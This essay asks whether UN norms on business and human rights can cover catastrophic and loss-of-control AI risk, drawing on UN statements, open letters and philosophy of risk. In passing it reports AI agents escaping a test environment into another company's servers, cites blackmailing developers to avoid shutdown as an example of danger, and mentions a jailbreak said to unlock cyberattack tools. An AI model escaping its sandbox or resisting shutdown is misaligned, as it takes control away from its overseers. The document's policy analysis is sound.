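# Can human rights norms for companies cover catastrophic and loss-of-control AI risk?

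## What do rights-based corporate norms ask of a company?

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) are the main international standard for how companies should treat the people their business affects. John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on the subject, prepared them over six years of research and consultation, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. The 31 principles, each with a commentary, apply to every state and every company, whatever its size, sector or location. They are not a treaty, and an opening clause rules out reading them as creating new obligations in international law.

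Human rights norms for companies apply to AI developers as they do to any other business. But the guidance was developed around harms such as polluted wells, evicted villages and child labour in supply chains. Some of the dangers people now fear from AI look very different, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon or a system that its makers cannot stop. To judge whether the norms can cover these dangers, one has to know what they require in an ordinary case.

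### Protect, respect, remedy

The principles have three pillars. First, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by others, including companies, and must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress it. A state is not automatically responsible for what a private firm does, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take those steps. Second, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing them and should address any harm they are involved in. Third, victims should have access to remedy through courts, regulators and complaints procedures, including some that companies run themselves.

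States have a "duty" and companies only a "responsibility" because human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them but generally place no direct legal obligations on companies. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a UN guide to the principles that Ruggie helped to prepare, explains this distinction. A company's legal liability therefore depends largely on national law. An earlier set of UN draft norms would have given companies nearly the full range of state duties, but for a limited list of rights. In his 2008 report to the United Nations, Ruggie argued that companies' responsibilities should not simply copy those of states, because companies are specialised economic bodies, not democratic public institutions. He proposed that companies have a narrower, more exact responsibility that applies to every recognised right.

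Ruggie based a company's responsibility to respect human rights on social expectation rather than on a treaty. Employees, communities, consumers and investors expect more of a company than the law requires, and a company that fails them can be judged in what he called the "courts of public opinion". The responsibility is not optional, even where local law is silent or unenforced, and a company cannot offset harm in one place with good works in another. But victims cannot sue on the Guiding Principles alone. Enforcement depends on a national statute, a contract or, at the least, pressure from investors. A standard that needs no ratification is appealing for a technology that changes faster than legislatures act. Its weakness is that people can hold a company accountable only for conduct that the public can see.

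### A hiring tool, from right to remedy

Suppose a retail chain buys software that ranks job applicants. The vendor trained it on past hiring decisions, and it scores people with disabilities below equally qualified applicants. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by the expert UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, deals mainly with harms of this kind. It applies the UN Guiding Principles to states and companies that buy or use AI.

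Principle 12 covers all internationally recognised human rights. The minimum is the International Bill of Human Rights (the Universal Declaration of 1948 and two covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights, the other on economic, social and cultural rights), which includes the right to life, and the International Labour Organization's principles on union freedom, forced labour, child labour and discrimination at work. Ruggie refused a shorter list, citing a study of 320 allegations of corporate abuse from 2005 to 2007, sorted by the right at stake. He concluded that there were few if any rights that business could not affect. The hiring tool, for example, bears on non-discrimination, privacy and the right to work.

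In the UN's terms, an "adverse impact" occurs when an action removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a right. The impact may be actual or potential, and a potential impact is called a human rights risk. This means a risk to people, which is distinct from a risk to the company's profits or reputation, though the two often occur together.

Under Principle 13, a company's responsibilities depend on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it, or is only linked to it through a business relationship. A chain that rejects applicants because of software's biased scores causes the discrimination and has to stop. If the vendor sold the software without testing it, it has probably contributed to the harm. It must end its own contribution and use its leverage (its ability to change the conduct of another party that does harm) to reduce any harm that remains. A bank that lent the vendor money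 has likely neither caused nor contributed to the harm, but the harm may be directly linked to its services through that relationship. The bank does not have to provide remedy, but it should use whatever leverage it has, try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

The line between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it is not sharp. The United Nations guide classes an internet company that hands user data to a government hunting dissidents as contribution, and the use of medical scans to select against female foetuses as direct linkage, though in both cases somebody else does the final wrong. "Activities" include omissions, so a company can also be at fault for what it neglected to do. But Ruggie tied responsibility to the harm that flows from a company's own activities and relationships, however far away the victims live, and refused to extend it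 to everything a company could influence.

How elaborate a company's precautions must be depends mainly on how severe the potential harm is. The commentary on Principle 14 measures severity by scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediable character (the limits on restoring people to a position at least equivalent to the one they had). A harm can be severe on one of these counts alone, and financial compensation makes a harm remediable only to the extent that it restores people to that position. Losing a chance at a job is less grave than losing a limb, but if thousands of employers use the same hiring software, the scope is large, and an applicant who never learns the reason for a rejection can hardly get it reversed. A company's size matters much less than severity. The United Nations guide gives the example of a mineral trader with fewer than ten staff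 that buys from a conflict zone and needs safeguards proportionate to that risk, despite its small size.

Ordinary risk assessment is based on both how bad an event would be and how likely it is. According to the same guide, severity is the predominant factor in human rights risk, though probability may help decide what to address first in some circumstances.

Principles 17 to 21 describe human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which a company identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for its harms to people's rights. The chain begins by assessing whom the software may harm and how, before switching it on and again whenever the software or its use changes. According to the commentary, the aim is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of ...". That means talking to disabled applicants and their organisations or, where this is impossible,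 to independent experts. The Working Group cites IBM, which brought in stakeholders to test its hiring tools for fairness. The evidence that this improved the system comes from an outside submission, and the Working Group gives no figures.

Next, the company has to act on what it found and make someone with authority and a budget responsible for the problem. The chain can demand bias tests from the vendor, stop using the software, or keep a person involved in the decision, which the staffing firm Adecco has adopted as an aim for recruitment. A single customer may have little influence over a large AI supplier, so the Working Group advises buyers to act together. The company then has to track whether the software still passes over disabled applicants, including by reviewing complaints. New York City already requires independent bias audits of AI systems that inform employment decisions. Finally,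 the company has to communicate its response, and should do so in a formal report where there is a risk of severe harm. The report should contain enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the response is adequate, without endangering anyone or revealing legitimate commercial secrets.

If the chain finds that it has caused or contributed to a harm, Principle 22 requires it to provide remedy or help provide it. Remedy covers apology, restitution, compensation, sanctions such as fines, and guarantees that the harm will not recur. In this case, it might mean a human review of the rejected applications, payment for lost wages and the withdrawal of the software. Principle 29 adds a complaints channel that people can use directly, without first going to court. The Working Group found that people who do not know an AI system assessed them cannot complain about it, and that those who do know struggle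 to document the harm. It recommended that states shift the burden of proof onto companies and public authorities.

Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address all its impacts at once should begin with the most severe and with those that delay would make irremediable. The ranking is relative to the company's other harms, with no absolute threshold. If the same chain sells clothes from a factory with locked fire exits, it should fix the exits before the software, though it still owes the applicants a response. The risks that rank highest are called salient risks.

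### The risks at issue

UN work on AI has mostly dealt with cases like the hiring tool. The Working Group focused mainly on "narrow AI", meaning systems built for specific tasks, and on organisations that do not develop AI themselves, though it noted that the principles apply at every stage of a system's life. It called for international red lines around real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring, all of which a state or company does deliberately to people it can observe. The UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026) lists algorithmic bias and the water and energy use of data centres among the harms to look for.

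Some human rights guidance also addresses AI developers. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's page *artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2025 report by the UN human rights office applied the Guiding Principles to technology companies, including those that design and develop AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development was preparing its own due diligence guidance at the time. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that a meeting in Geneva in July 2026 launched a joint project of the UN human rights office and the consultancy BSR on building due diligence into the design of AI products.

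The UN human rights office came closer to addressing population-wide harm in another 2026 report, this one on the duties of states. According to CADE's summary, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, due diligence must address collective and cumulative harms as well as individual ones. But the areas the office identified as high-risk were policing, borders, migration, welfare and the military.

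Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, raise dangers on a different scale. Catastrophic risk is a chance of harm as severe as mass death or the collapse of vital systems, with human extinction as the extreme case. Its probability may be low or unknown, and an unknown probability is harder to plan for. Insurers can use records of past floods to price a once-in-a-thousand-years flood, but there are no records of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

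Misuse of released capabilities is a more familiar worry. Many abilities of an AI model are dual-use. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a maintainer repair them or an intruder get in. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks under malicious use. In these cases, someone other than the developer does the harm, using something the developer made available. A developer can cut off access to a model it offers over the internet, but it cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them.

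Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts, defines it more strictly, as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system to have the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely and how severe such scenarios would be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that they need not all end in extinction, and that even irreversible ones would vary in severity.

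*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. The definition also covers gradual change, in which AI systems come to hold more and more economic, cultural and governmental influence. When control is lost gradually, there may be no single escape and no single developer to blame.

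The categories of catastrophe, misuse and loss of control overlap, because the first describes how large a harm is and the other two describe how it happens. Most misuse falls far short of catastrophe. If a model helps someone commit a single fraud, for example, there is one victim, whom an investigator can usually identify.

Four features of the framework may not fit the larger risks. It depends on an identifiable rights-holder, meaning a person whose human rights a company's conduct may harm. It also ranks harms by severity, attributes them to particular companies, and calls for remedy. The hiring case fits all four features: the rejected applicant is the rights-holder, the applicant's loss can be compared with other losses, the retailer and the vendor can be held to account, and the application can be reopened.

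## Who wants these norms to cover catastrophic risk, and who objects?

Human rights specialists were already proposing their standards as an answer to extreme AI risk in 2023. That July the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a research organisation, noted in *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* that some scientists considered uncontrolled AI at least as urgent a threat as nuclear war or a pandemic. IHRB wanted governments and companies to build on existing human rights guidance, which had played little part in their plans for AI. But the risks it listed were disinformation, loss of privacy, discrimination and unemployment, and it did not explain how guidance written for those would work against a threat to everyone at once.

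### Türk's change of emphasis

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took up existential risk later. When he opened the UN's annual forum on business and human rights in November 2025, he spoke about the power of large companies and how easily people could misuse generative AI, according to UN News' *UN rights chief* (2025). Sharma (2026) reports in *UN rights chief* that when an interviewer at a February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi asked him for the biggest human rights risks of rapid AI expansion, he began with inequity, then bias and discrimination. He wanted companies to assess the human rights impact of AI tools when they design, launch and market them, much as drug makers test a medicine before selling it. He also said technology companies must follow the UN's principles on business and human rights.

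Türk did mention losing control in that interview. He said developers who knew little about fundamental principles reminded him of Frankenstein's monster: "you develop something that you don't control anymore". But his example was Myanmar, where hate speech against the Rohingya spread on social media. In that case the platforms' owners failed to control what people did with their product, but the software did not act against its makers' intentions.

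By September Türk was talking about loss of control in the AI safety sense. In July OpenAI had revealed that its agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. On 7 September Türk told the UN Human Rights Council that he shared the fear of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (Katanich, 2026) reports him saying that an AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. He called for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI development or supply it to agree on red lines, with independent verification and closer cooperation on security between companies.

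These would be a new kind of red line for the UN's human rights experts. The Working Group's earlier list covered uses of AI, such as social scoring and mass surveillance, and the prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act that Katanich describes also mostly cover uses. A rule against systems that escape their tests would restrict what a model can do, however its owner intends to use it. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* (2026) reports that in the same speech, Türk backed an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. The Human Rights Council cannot impose any of these restrictions on states.

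He also raised his older concerns in the speech. *UN* (Raja, 2026), an account of it for the Third World Network, records that he went on to discuss AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment, and attacked the "almost unlimited power" a handful of men hold over the technology. He had begun by accusing "tech moguls", populists and vested interests of persuading people that such trends are inevitable (*HRC63*, 2026, the UN's recording of the session). In February he had described AI as a matter of who holds power and how they use it. Existential risk fits that account as its most extreme case, in which a few companies are taking a gamble on behalf of everyone else.

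A week later he sent an open letter to states and AI developers. He wrote that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change" that would affect generations to come, according to an AFP report in the Jamaica Observer, *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026). Reach and irreversibility are also two of the Guiding Principles' measures of severity.

The fullest account of the letter is a UN News report, Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Most of the specific demands it describes fall on states. Türk called on governments that host frontier developers to make them report serious incidents, to verify what their systems can do, and to make human rights due diligence mandatory. He called on China and the United States to align their rules so that companies cannot play one against the other, and on all states to work through international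 institutions. In his speech he had promised to urge companies to take whatever steps they could to reduce risks immediately. In the letter he welcomed an essay that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had published two days earlier, arguing for continued progress at a pace that leaves time for safeguards. But he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient".

The demand for due diligence would make the central process of the Guiding Principles a legal requirement, although UN News does not mention the Principles in its account. Türk also named the rights at stake (life, food, privacy, health and security) and said people should judge AI's risks primarily by their impact on human rights.

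In the letter, Türk wrote that no single company should choose which risks "the world must accept", as Global Issues reports. This goes further than the Guiding Principles, under which a company does its own assessment and sets its own priorities. That may be tolerable for a clothing retailer, because a misjudgement harms a limited number of people and outsiders can often find out about it. Türk argues that a frontier developer should not be the only judge of its own work when the public could suffer irreversible harm, so he wants due diligence together with outside verification. He was still dissatisfied in November, when Euronews published *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief* (2026).

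### The demand for a moratorium

On 29 September, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate worldwide halt to frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Their fields include digital rights, labour rights, corporate accountability, racial and gender justice, and the environment. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian signatory, published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

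The signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with the potential to cause "severe or widespread harm to humans". They want governments to stop the development, financing and sale of such models and start negotiating a binding treaty. Companies should stop work and cooperate with regulators. Investors should pause funding and use their leverage to make the companies they own stop too. The moratorium would end only when five conditions hold:

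- Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, against internationally agreed safety and human rights standards. Certification has to cover containment and shutdown.
- Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents, known risks, failed tests and corrective action.
- Companies carry out continuing human rights and environmental due diligence across the whole AI value chain, with civil and criminal liability for companies and their executives.
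- Governments prohibit systems whose capabilities nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it.
- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors, health and finance among them.

The third condition is the only one that comes directly from the business and human rights tradition, and the signatories have changed it a good deal. The Guiding Principles carry no legal penalties of their own, but under the statement an executive could face prosecution. The principles also treat due diligence as something a company does while it operates, whereas the statement makes it one of the conditions for resuming business.

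The principles' list of steps for companies has nothing close to the fourth condition, but UN advice to states does. According to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, the UN human rights office's 2026 report on AI recommended that states prohibit or refrain from using certain systems where they cannot effectively reduce serious risks. The office had state uses such as policing in mind, while the signatories apply the same reasoning to what a model can do.

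The signatories cite experts' warnings of an existential threat, but they also list mass fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth, all of which they say AI is already causing or making worse. This range of concerns makes for a broad coalition but leaves the argument for a total halt somewhat open to objection. Fraud and surveillance usually call for rules on particular products and customers. A worldwide halt to development is much easier to justify by a danger that no later rule could undo, and the signatories defer to other people's expertise on that danger.

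### The complaint about imagined catastrophes

Some human rights scholars object to how much attention catastrophic risk gets. Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, wrote in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (23 September 2026) that "imagined future catastrophes" had taken over public discussion of AI risk, while AI's current effects on people and their rights got too little attention.

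They argue that somebody chooses which dangers to name and measure, although people talk about risk as if it were an objective property of a model that experts can find, measure and fix. Frontier developers publish their own classifications of risk, which serve their operational needs and shape what everyone else worries about. Words such as "mitigation" and "safeguard" lead people to look for technical repairs. Once the public accepts that risk is a property of the model, managing it becomes a job for the laboratory that built the model and the specialists who test it, and questions of rights, accountability and remedy get little attention.

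Domino and Weedon's main example is a dispute from June 2026. Shortly after Anthropic released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government issued an export control directive and Anthropic suspended access. Officials cited a possible jailbreak (a way around the models' safeguards) that could unlock cyberattack tools. Anthropic disputed this. The government did not explain its procedure or its standard of evidence, and it eventually lifted the restrictions. Domino and Weedon write that the discussion that followed was about capabilities and thresholds, and that Anthropic responded with a framework for grading jailbreaks and a programme for reporting them. They make a similar point about the Hugging Face incident. Newspapers wrote of a "rogue" agent, and an independent investigation excluded governance from its scope even though it described several human decisions that had contributed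 to the incident.

This objection is a warning about how people describe loss of control, and it applies even if loss of control is possible. It also gives some support to those who want to extend human rights norms. The Guiding Principles focus on what a company did or failed to do, and on the people it affected. Applied to an escaped agent, they would lead an investigator back to the staff who configured the test, as Domino and Weedon want. Domino and Weedon disagree with Türk less about the standard than about whether talk of existential risk helps anyone apply it.

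### Employees, rights groups and safety groups

In 2026, two groups responded to the same worry with very different open letters. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement to the US government. In October, the MAP-AI project, which two organisations run to widen participation in AI governance, published *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*. It had 80 endorsers at its release (MAP-AI 2026) and 84 by the time *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier 2026) compared the two letters with two other letters about independent evaluation. Most of the 84 are academics, campaigners and technical experts from the "global majority", meaning roughly the world outside Europe and North America.

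Both groups blame competition. The employees say that rivalry between companies and between countries drives the pursuit of new capabilities and hinders safety work and coordination. They want the US government to help "buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The MAP-AI signatories object to the same race because it deepens existing inequality and moves too fast for regulators who already lacked capacity. They address everyone involved in AI and want inclusive, rights-centred oversight.

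Pielemeier found that the signatories of all four letters want independent oversight, and that all but the employees stress shared standards. Few people signed more than one letter, which he takes as a sign of poor coordination in the field. He has an interest here, since he directs the Global Network Initiative, which helps to lead MAP-AI, but the small overlap is evident from the lists of names. The people with the closest view of frontier models and the people who speak for those the models may harm are mostly not working together, which weakens a standard enforced mainly by public opinion.

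Other safety advocates leave human rights out. On 16 September a group that included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which both work on extreme AI risks, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen also signed. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they call the most advanced systems a catastrophic and plausibly existential risk. They want the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to examine models, and Congress to leave room for stronger state laws. Their reasons are public safety, national security and the future of American communities, and the only rights they mention are those of US states to regulate.

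In March, The Elders (2026), a group of former national leaders, published a declaration based on similar reasoning. In it, AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government argued that a government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens, and that the harms are already visible and spreading.

These people do not seem to need human rights norms, though none of them attacks the norms, and a safety researcher could give good reasons for doing without them. Companies carrying out due diligence look for specific impacts on specific people, which is too narrow if everyone is in danger and nobody can say who will suffer first. Due diligence also relies on consultation and review, which may be too slow when a new model arrives every few months. A legislator can require a shutdown test without deciding whose right an untested system would infringe.

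Leaving rights out also has a drawback, because an argument from the safety of American communities gives a US senator no reason to care what happens to someone in Lagos or Dhaka. Human rights belong to people wherever they live, and the Guiding Principles hold a company responsible for the harm it does abroad as well as at home. This is probably the best reason to include rights in an argument about a danger that would cross borders.

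### Does one worry displace the other?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the crowding-out claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's present effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms, which worried them more in any case.

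That is good evidence about public opinion, and it counts against the simplest version of the claim. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a citizen can worry about two things at once, but a regulator with ten investigators has to choose what to investigate. A few headlines are also much less exposure than the weeks of coverage in September 2026.

The record of that year is, if anything, consistent with the experiments. Türk added existential risk to his agenda without dropping discrimination, work or privacy. The moratorium's signatories put present harms and extinction in the same paragraph. In the European Union, a ban on AI-generated sexual images made without consent takes effect in December 2026, after months of headlines about runaway systems. This evidence is inconclusive because work on such bans often starts long before they take effect, and nobody can observe how much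 more legislators would have done about discrimination in a calmer year. A proper test would compare enforcement cases, budgets and legislative time before and after a surge of alarm.

Domino and Weedon's examples do not supply that comparison either. They show that companies and officials gave technical answers to events they had described in technical terms, but not that victims of biased software lost help they would otherwise have had. If attention really is scarce, the same argument also works in reverse, because UN guidance on AI concentrated for years on hiring tools, surveillance and welfare systems and largely left out frontier models.

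The usual reply to the crowding-out worry is that the same measures can serve both causes, and the demands overlap a great deal. Türk, the moratorium's signatories and the groups that wrote to the Senate all want independent examination of AI models. Türk and the signatories also want companies to report serious incidents and carry out mandatory due diligence. An inspector with access to a developer's records could look for signs of discrimination and signs that a model evades its controls.

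Whether the inspector checks for both kinds of harm depends on the instructions. A test for cyberattack skills will not reveal that a model marks down disabled applicants, and a rule on reporting "serious incidents" may never capture a thousand small, unfair rejections. Domino and Weedon's point about classification matters most here, because whoever writes the list of reportable harms decides which victims the shared system covers. Due diligence under the Guiding Principles has an advantage because it starts from every recognised right, so its scope cannot exclude either kind of harm.

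On some questions the two aims directly conflict. In February Türk wanted AI tools to be used and developed everywhere, so that a handful of North American companies would no longer hold the power. A moratorium on frontier models would stop a new developer in Nairobi as well as OpenAI, and if the United States and China agreed on controls between themselves, most of the world's governments would have no say in them.

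## Can a risk violate a right before anyone is harmed?

The Guiding Principles ask companies to prevent harm as well as remedy the harm they have done, so a frontier developer cannot defend itself by saying that nobody has died yet. But a company can have a duty to be careful without owing that duty to anyone in particular. If a developer runs a dangerous experiment that happens to end well, it is unclear whether it violated the rights of the people it endangered. If people have no right not to be endangered in this way, a catastrophic risk violates nobody's rights until the catastrophe happens, and the worst catastrophes would leave no survivors to bring a complaint.

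### The stove and the revolver

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, described a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. He asked how likely a crossing must be before the risk alone violates the right, and he could not find a principled answer. If every risk counts, nobody may drive a car or light a stove, because either might kill a neighbour. But a man who plays Russian roulette on a stranger violates none of the stranger's rights if the chamber is empty and risk alone never counts.

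Nozick saw a problem with the obvious solution, which is to treat an act as a violation once the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability reaches a fixed value. Severe harms would then count at lower probabilities than mild ones, but the same calculation would apply to harms that are certain. A thief who took something worth less than the fixed value would violate no right, yet the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny or a pin does. Because that tradition sets no minimum for certain harms, it gives no basis for setting one for uncertain harms. In a footnote, Nozick allowed that some other theory might judge risky acts by considerations besides probability, but he thought nobody had yet produced a satisfactory one.

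He also saw that small risks add up. A thousand acts may together be frightening even if each is too unlikely to hurt anyone to cause fear, and no single person is responsible for the total. A society might decide that railways are worth the danger to passers-by but reject compulsory Russian roulette, even if the revolver has so many chambers that the odds of harm are the same. But somebody has to be entitled to make that decision, and Türk raises a similar point when he objects to a single company choosing which risks the world must accept.

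In "Imposing Risks", an essay from the mid-1980s, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She held that it was permissible to turn on the stove, but also that she ought not to have caused the death. On this view, the neighbour has a right not to be killed, and whether anyone infringed it depends on what happens. That is tolerable for a risk like using a stove, but if it were the whole moral account of a risk to everyone's life, grounds for complaint would arise only after everyone who could complain was dead.

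### A right that can give way

*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) examines two solutions to the "Paralysis Problem", the worry that a right against risk would forbid ordinary activities. A rights theorist can set a threshold below which a risk violates no right, or can accept that rights are not absolute and require compensation for every infringement.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends a version of the second. He holds that people have a right that others not impose any risk of harm on them, however small. To avoid forbidding almost all action, he argues that infringing a right is often permissible. Suppose a woman suddenly needs a small dose of a drug to survive, and a neighbour who is away on holiday has plenty of it. She may take the dose, but she owes the neighbour for it afterwards. The debt shows that the neighbour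 still had the right when she infringed it. If the neighbour had needed the same dose to live, it would have been wrong for her to take it. The heavier the burden on the rights-holder, the more good an infringement must do to be permissible.

McCarthy measures the burden of a risk as the size of the harm times its probability. A 10% chance of a harm of ten units burdens a person as much as a 1% chance of a hundred units, or one unit for certain. Driving past someone's house imposes a tiny burden, which a tiny benefit is enough to justify. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation imposes a burden so large that no benefit would justify it without their consent, except in cases such as self-defence.

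One objection is that some equal risks do not seem equally wrong. McCarthy compares a Sunday driver who exposes a man beside the road to a one-in-a-million chance of death with someone who imposes the same risk, for the same pleasure, by aiming a million-chamber revolver at the man and pulling the trigger. Most people would allow only the drive. McCarthy suggests that they are responding to intention, and that a theory of rights can consider both intention and the size of the risk. A frontier developer resembles the driver in that it does not want anyone to die, and its defence has to rest on the size of the risk and the amount of good its work does.

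Thomson doubted that a risk as trivial as a one-in-ten-million chance of death could infringe a right. She considered a right against high risks only, but rejected it. McCarthy tests that idea with a man who wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold for a high risk lies between those two figures, using the pond violates a right and using the river does not, even though the expected number of deaths is one from the river and only a hundred-thousandth from the pond. Such a threshold would reward a company for spreading a danger more widely. McCarthy answers that the small claims of the million combine into a strong one, though he concedes that philosophers have no settled account of how rights add up.

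None of this explains why mere exposure to a risk should wrong a person who comes to no harm. John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, has offered an explanation based on autonomy. On his account, a person who imposes a risk closes off options that would otherwise have been safe, whether or not the victim ever finds out. Fear cannot be the explanation, because then a risk that nobody notices would wrong no one. But as Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, notes in its discussion of an Oberdiek article, showing that risking can be wrong does not settle which risks are wrong. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe denies that such a risk is itself a harm but accepts that the careless conduct is wrongful. Rowe may well be correct, but there can still be a right against risk, because people can wrong one another without making anyone worse off. For example, a trespasser who walks through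 an empty house wrongs its owner even if he leaves everything in place.

Oberdiek's explanation also fits extinction better than it fits most dangers, because nobody can move away from a system that might kill everyone, whereas a family living beside a refinery can in principle move.

### Fair terms for sharing risk

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) starts from the same right but distrusts any approach that simply weighs total risks against total benefits. He describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would then have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the manager sends the repairman and 10 if he releases the gas. Hansson argues that a rational manager may still refuse to send the repairman, because sacrificing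 one person this way would be unfair and infringe his rights.

Hansson therefore asks when someone may override a person's right not to be exposed to risk. He works towards an answer by proposing rules and repairing them:

- If a greater benefit to anybody at all is enough, a company may endanger one person to enrich another.
- If the benefit has to go to the person exposed, road traffic is impossible, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's journey.
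- If people may trade risks through a social system that leaves each of them better off, traffic is allowed again. But so is a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society.

His final rule permits exposing a person to risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The burden of justification also changes, because whoever creates the risk has to show why this particular woman should bear it, not just that the total benefits outweigh the total risks.

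This is the most useful of these proposals for judging a company, because it replaces a question about probability with questions that outsiders can investigate: who benefits, who bears the danger and whether the exposure is mutual. Drivers endanger each other, but only a handful of companies can endanger everyone with a frontier model, and a farmer in Malawi can't expose them to a similar danger. The rule's weakness is that "equitable" still needs a definition, and Hansson calls the whole proposal preliminary.

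### Before the event or after it

T. M. Scanlon's 1998 version of contractualism holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principles that would allow it. It compares one person's objection with another's, so a million headaches never add up to outweigh a single death. For risky acts, contractualists have to decide whether to base these objections on each person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or on what people actually suffer (*ex post*).

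In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defended the first approach. In one of his cases, a million children have a fatal virus. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with a limp. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of a full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. Most parents would probably choose the second for their own child, and since every child has the same prospects, no child has a good objection to it beforehand. But if the choice is judged by its results, about a thousand children have died, and the objection of any one of them outweighs another child's objection to a limp.

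The *ex ante* approach explains why society may permit vaccination and air travel, even though they kill a few people unpredictably. But if a blood test could show which thousand children the second vaccine would fail, those children would have an overwhelming objection, though the number of deaths would be the same. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that this gives moral weight to irrelevant facts about people's identities. He proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* likewise concludes that contractualists should judge after the event.

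The *ex ante* approach also has trouble explaining compensation. If a risky practice was justified because each person's prospects were good enough beforehand, it is hard to see why its victims should be owed anything. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* counts this against the approach. The *ex post* approach, by contrast, risks forbidding too much. Air travel will eventually kill someone on the ground, and no passenger's holiday is worth that person's life, so the approach seems to rule out flying. *The Luckless and the Doomed* accepts that this is a problem but maintains that the *ex post* view can survive it.

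Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* distinguishes objective risk from ignorance. A coin not yet tossed carries objective risk, whereas a card lying face down is already fixed and the player just doesn't know which card it is. Steuwer would discount a person's complaint for objective risk but not for mere ignorance. A finished model may be more like the card. If training has already given it a disposition to escape control, a 0.1% risk estimate partly reflects the developer's ignorance, which the developer could not use to discount the complaints of the people exposed. This view is morally attractive but hard to apply, because nobody can know the objective risk before deciding whether to release the model.

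### Why extinction is not a thinly spread harm

Most industrial disasters kill a small share of the people at risk. Extinction would kill all of them, so an equally likely extinction event poses a higher risk to each person. The table compares four disasters, each with an illustrative 0.1% chance of happening in a given year, assuming a world of 8 billion people and victims struck at random.

| Deaths if it happens | Each person's yearly chance of dying from it | Expected deaths per year |
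|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 8 million | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 800 million | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |

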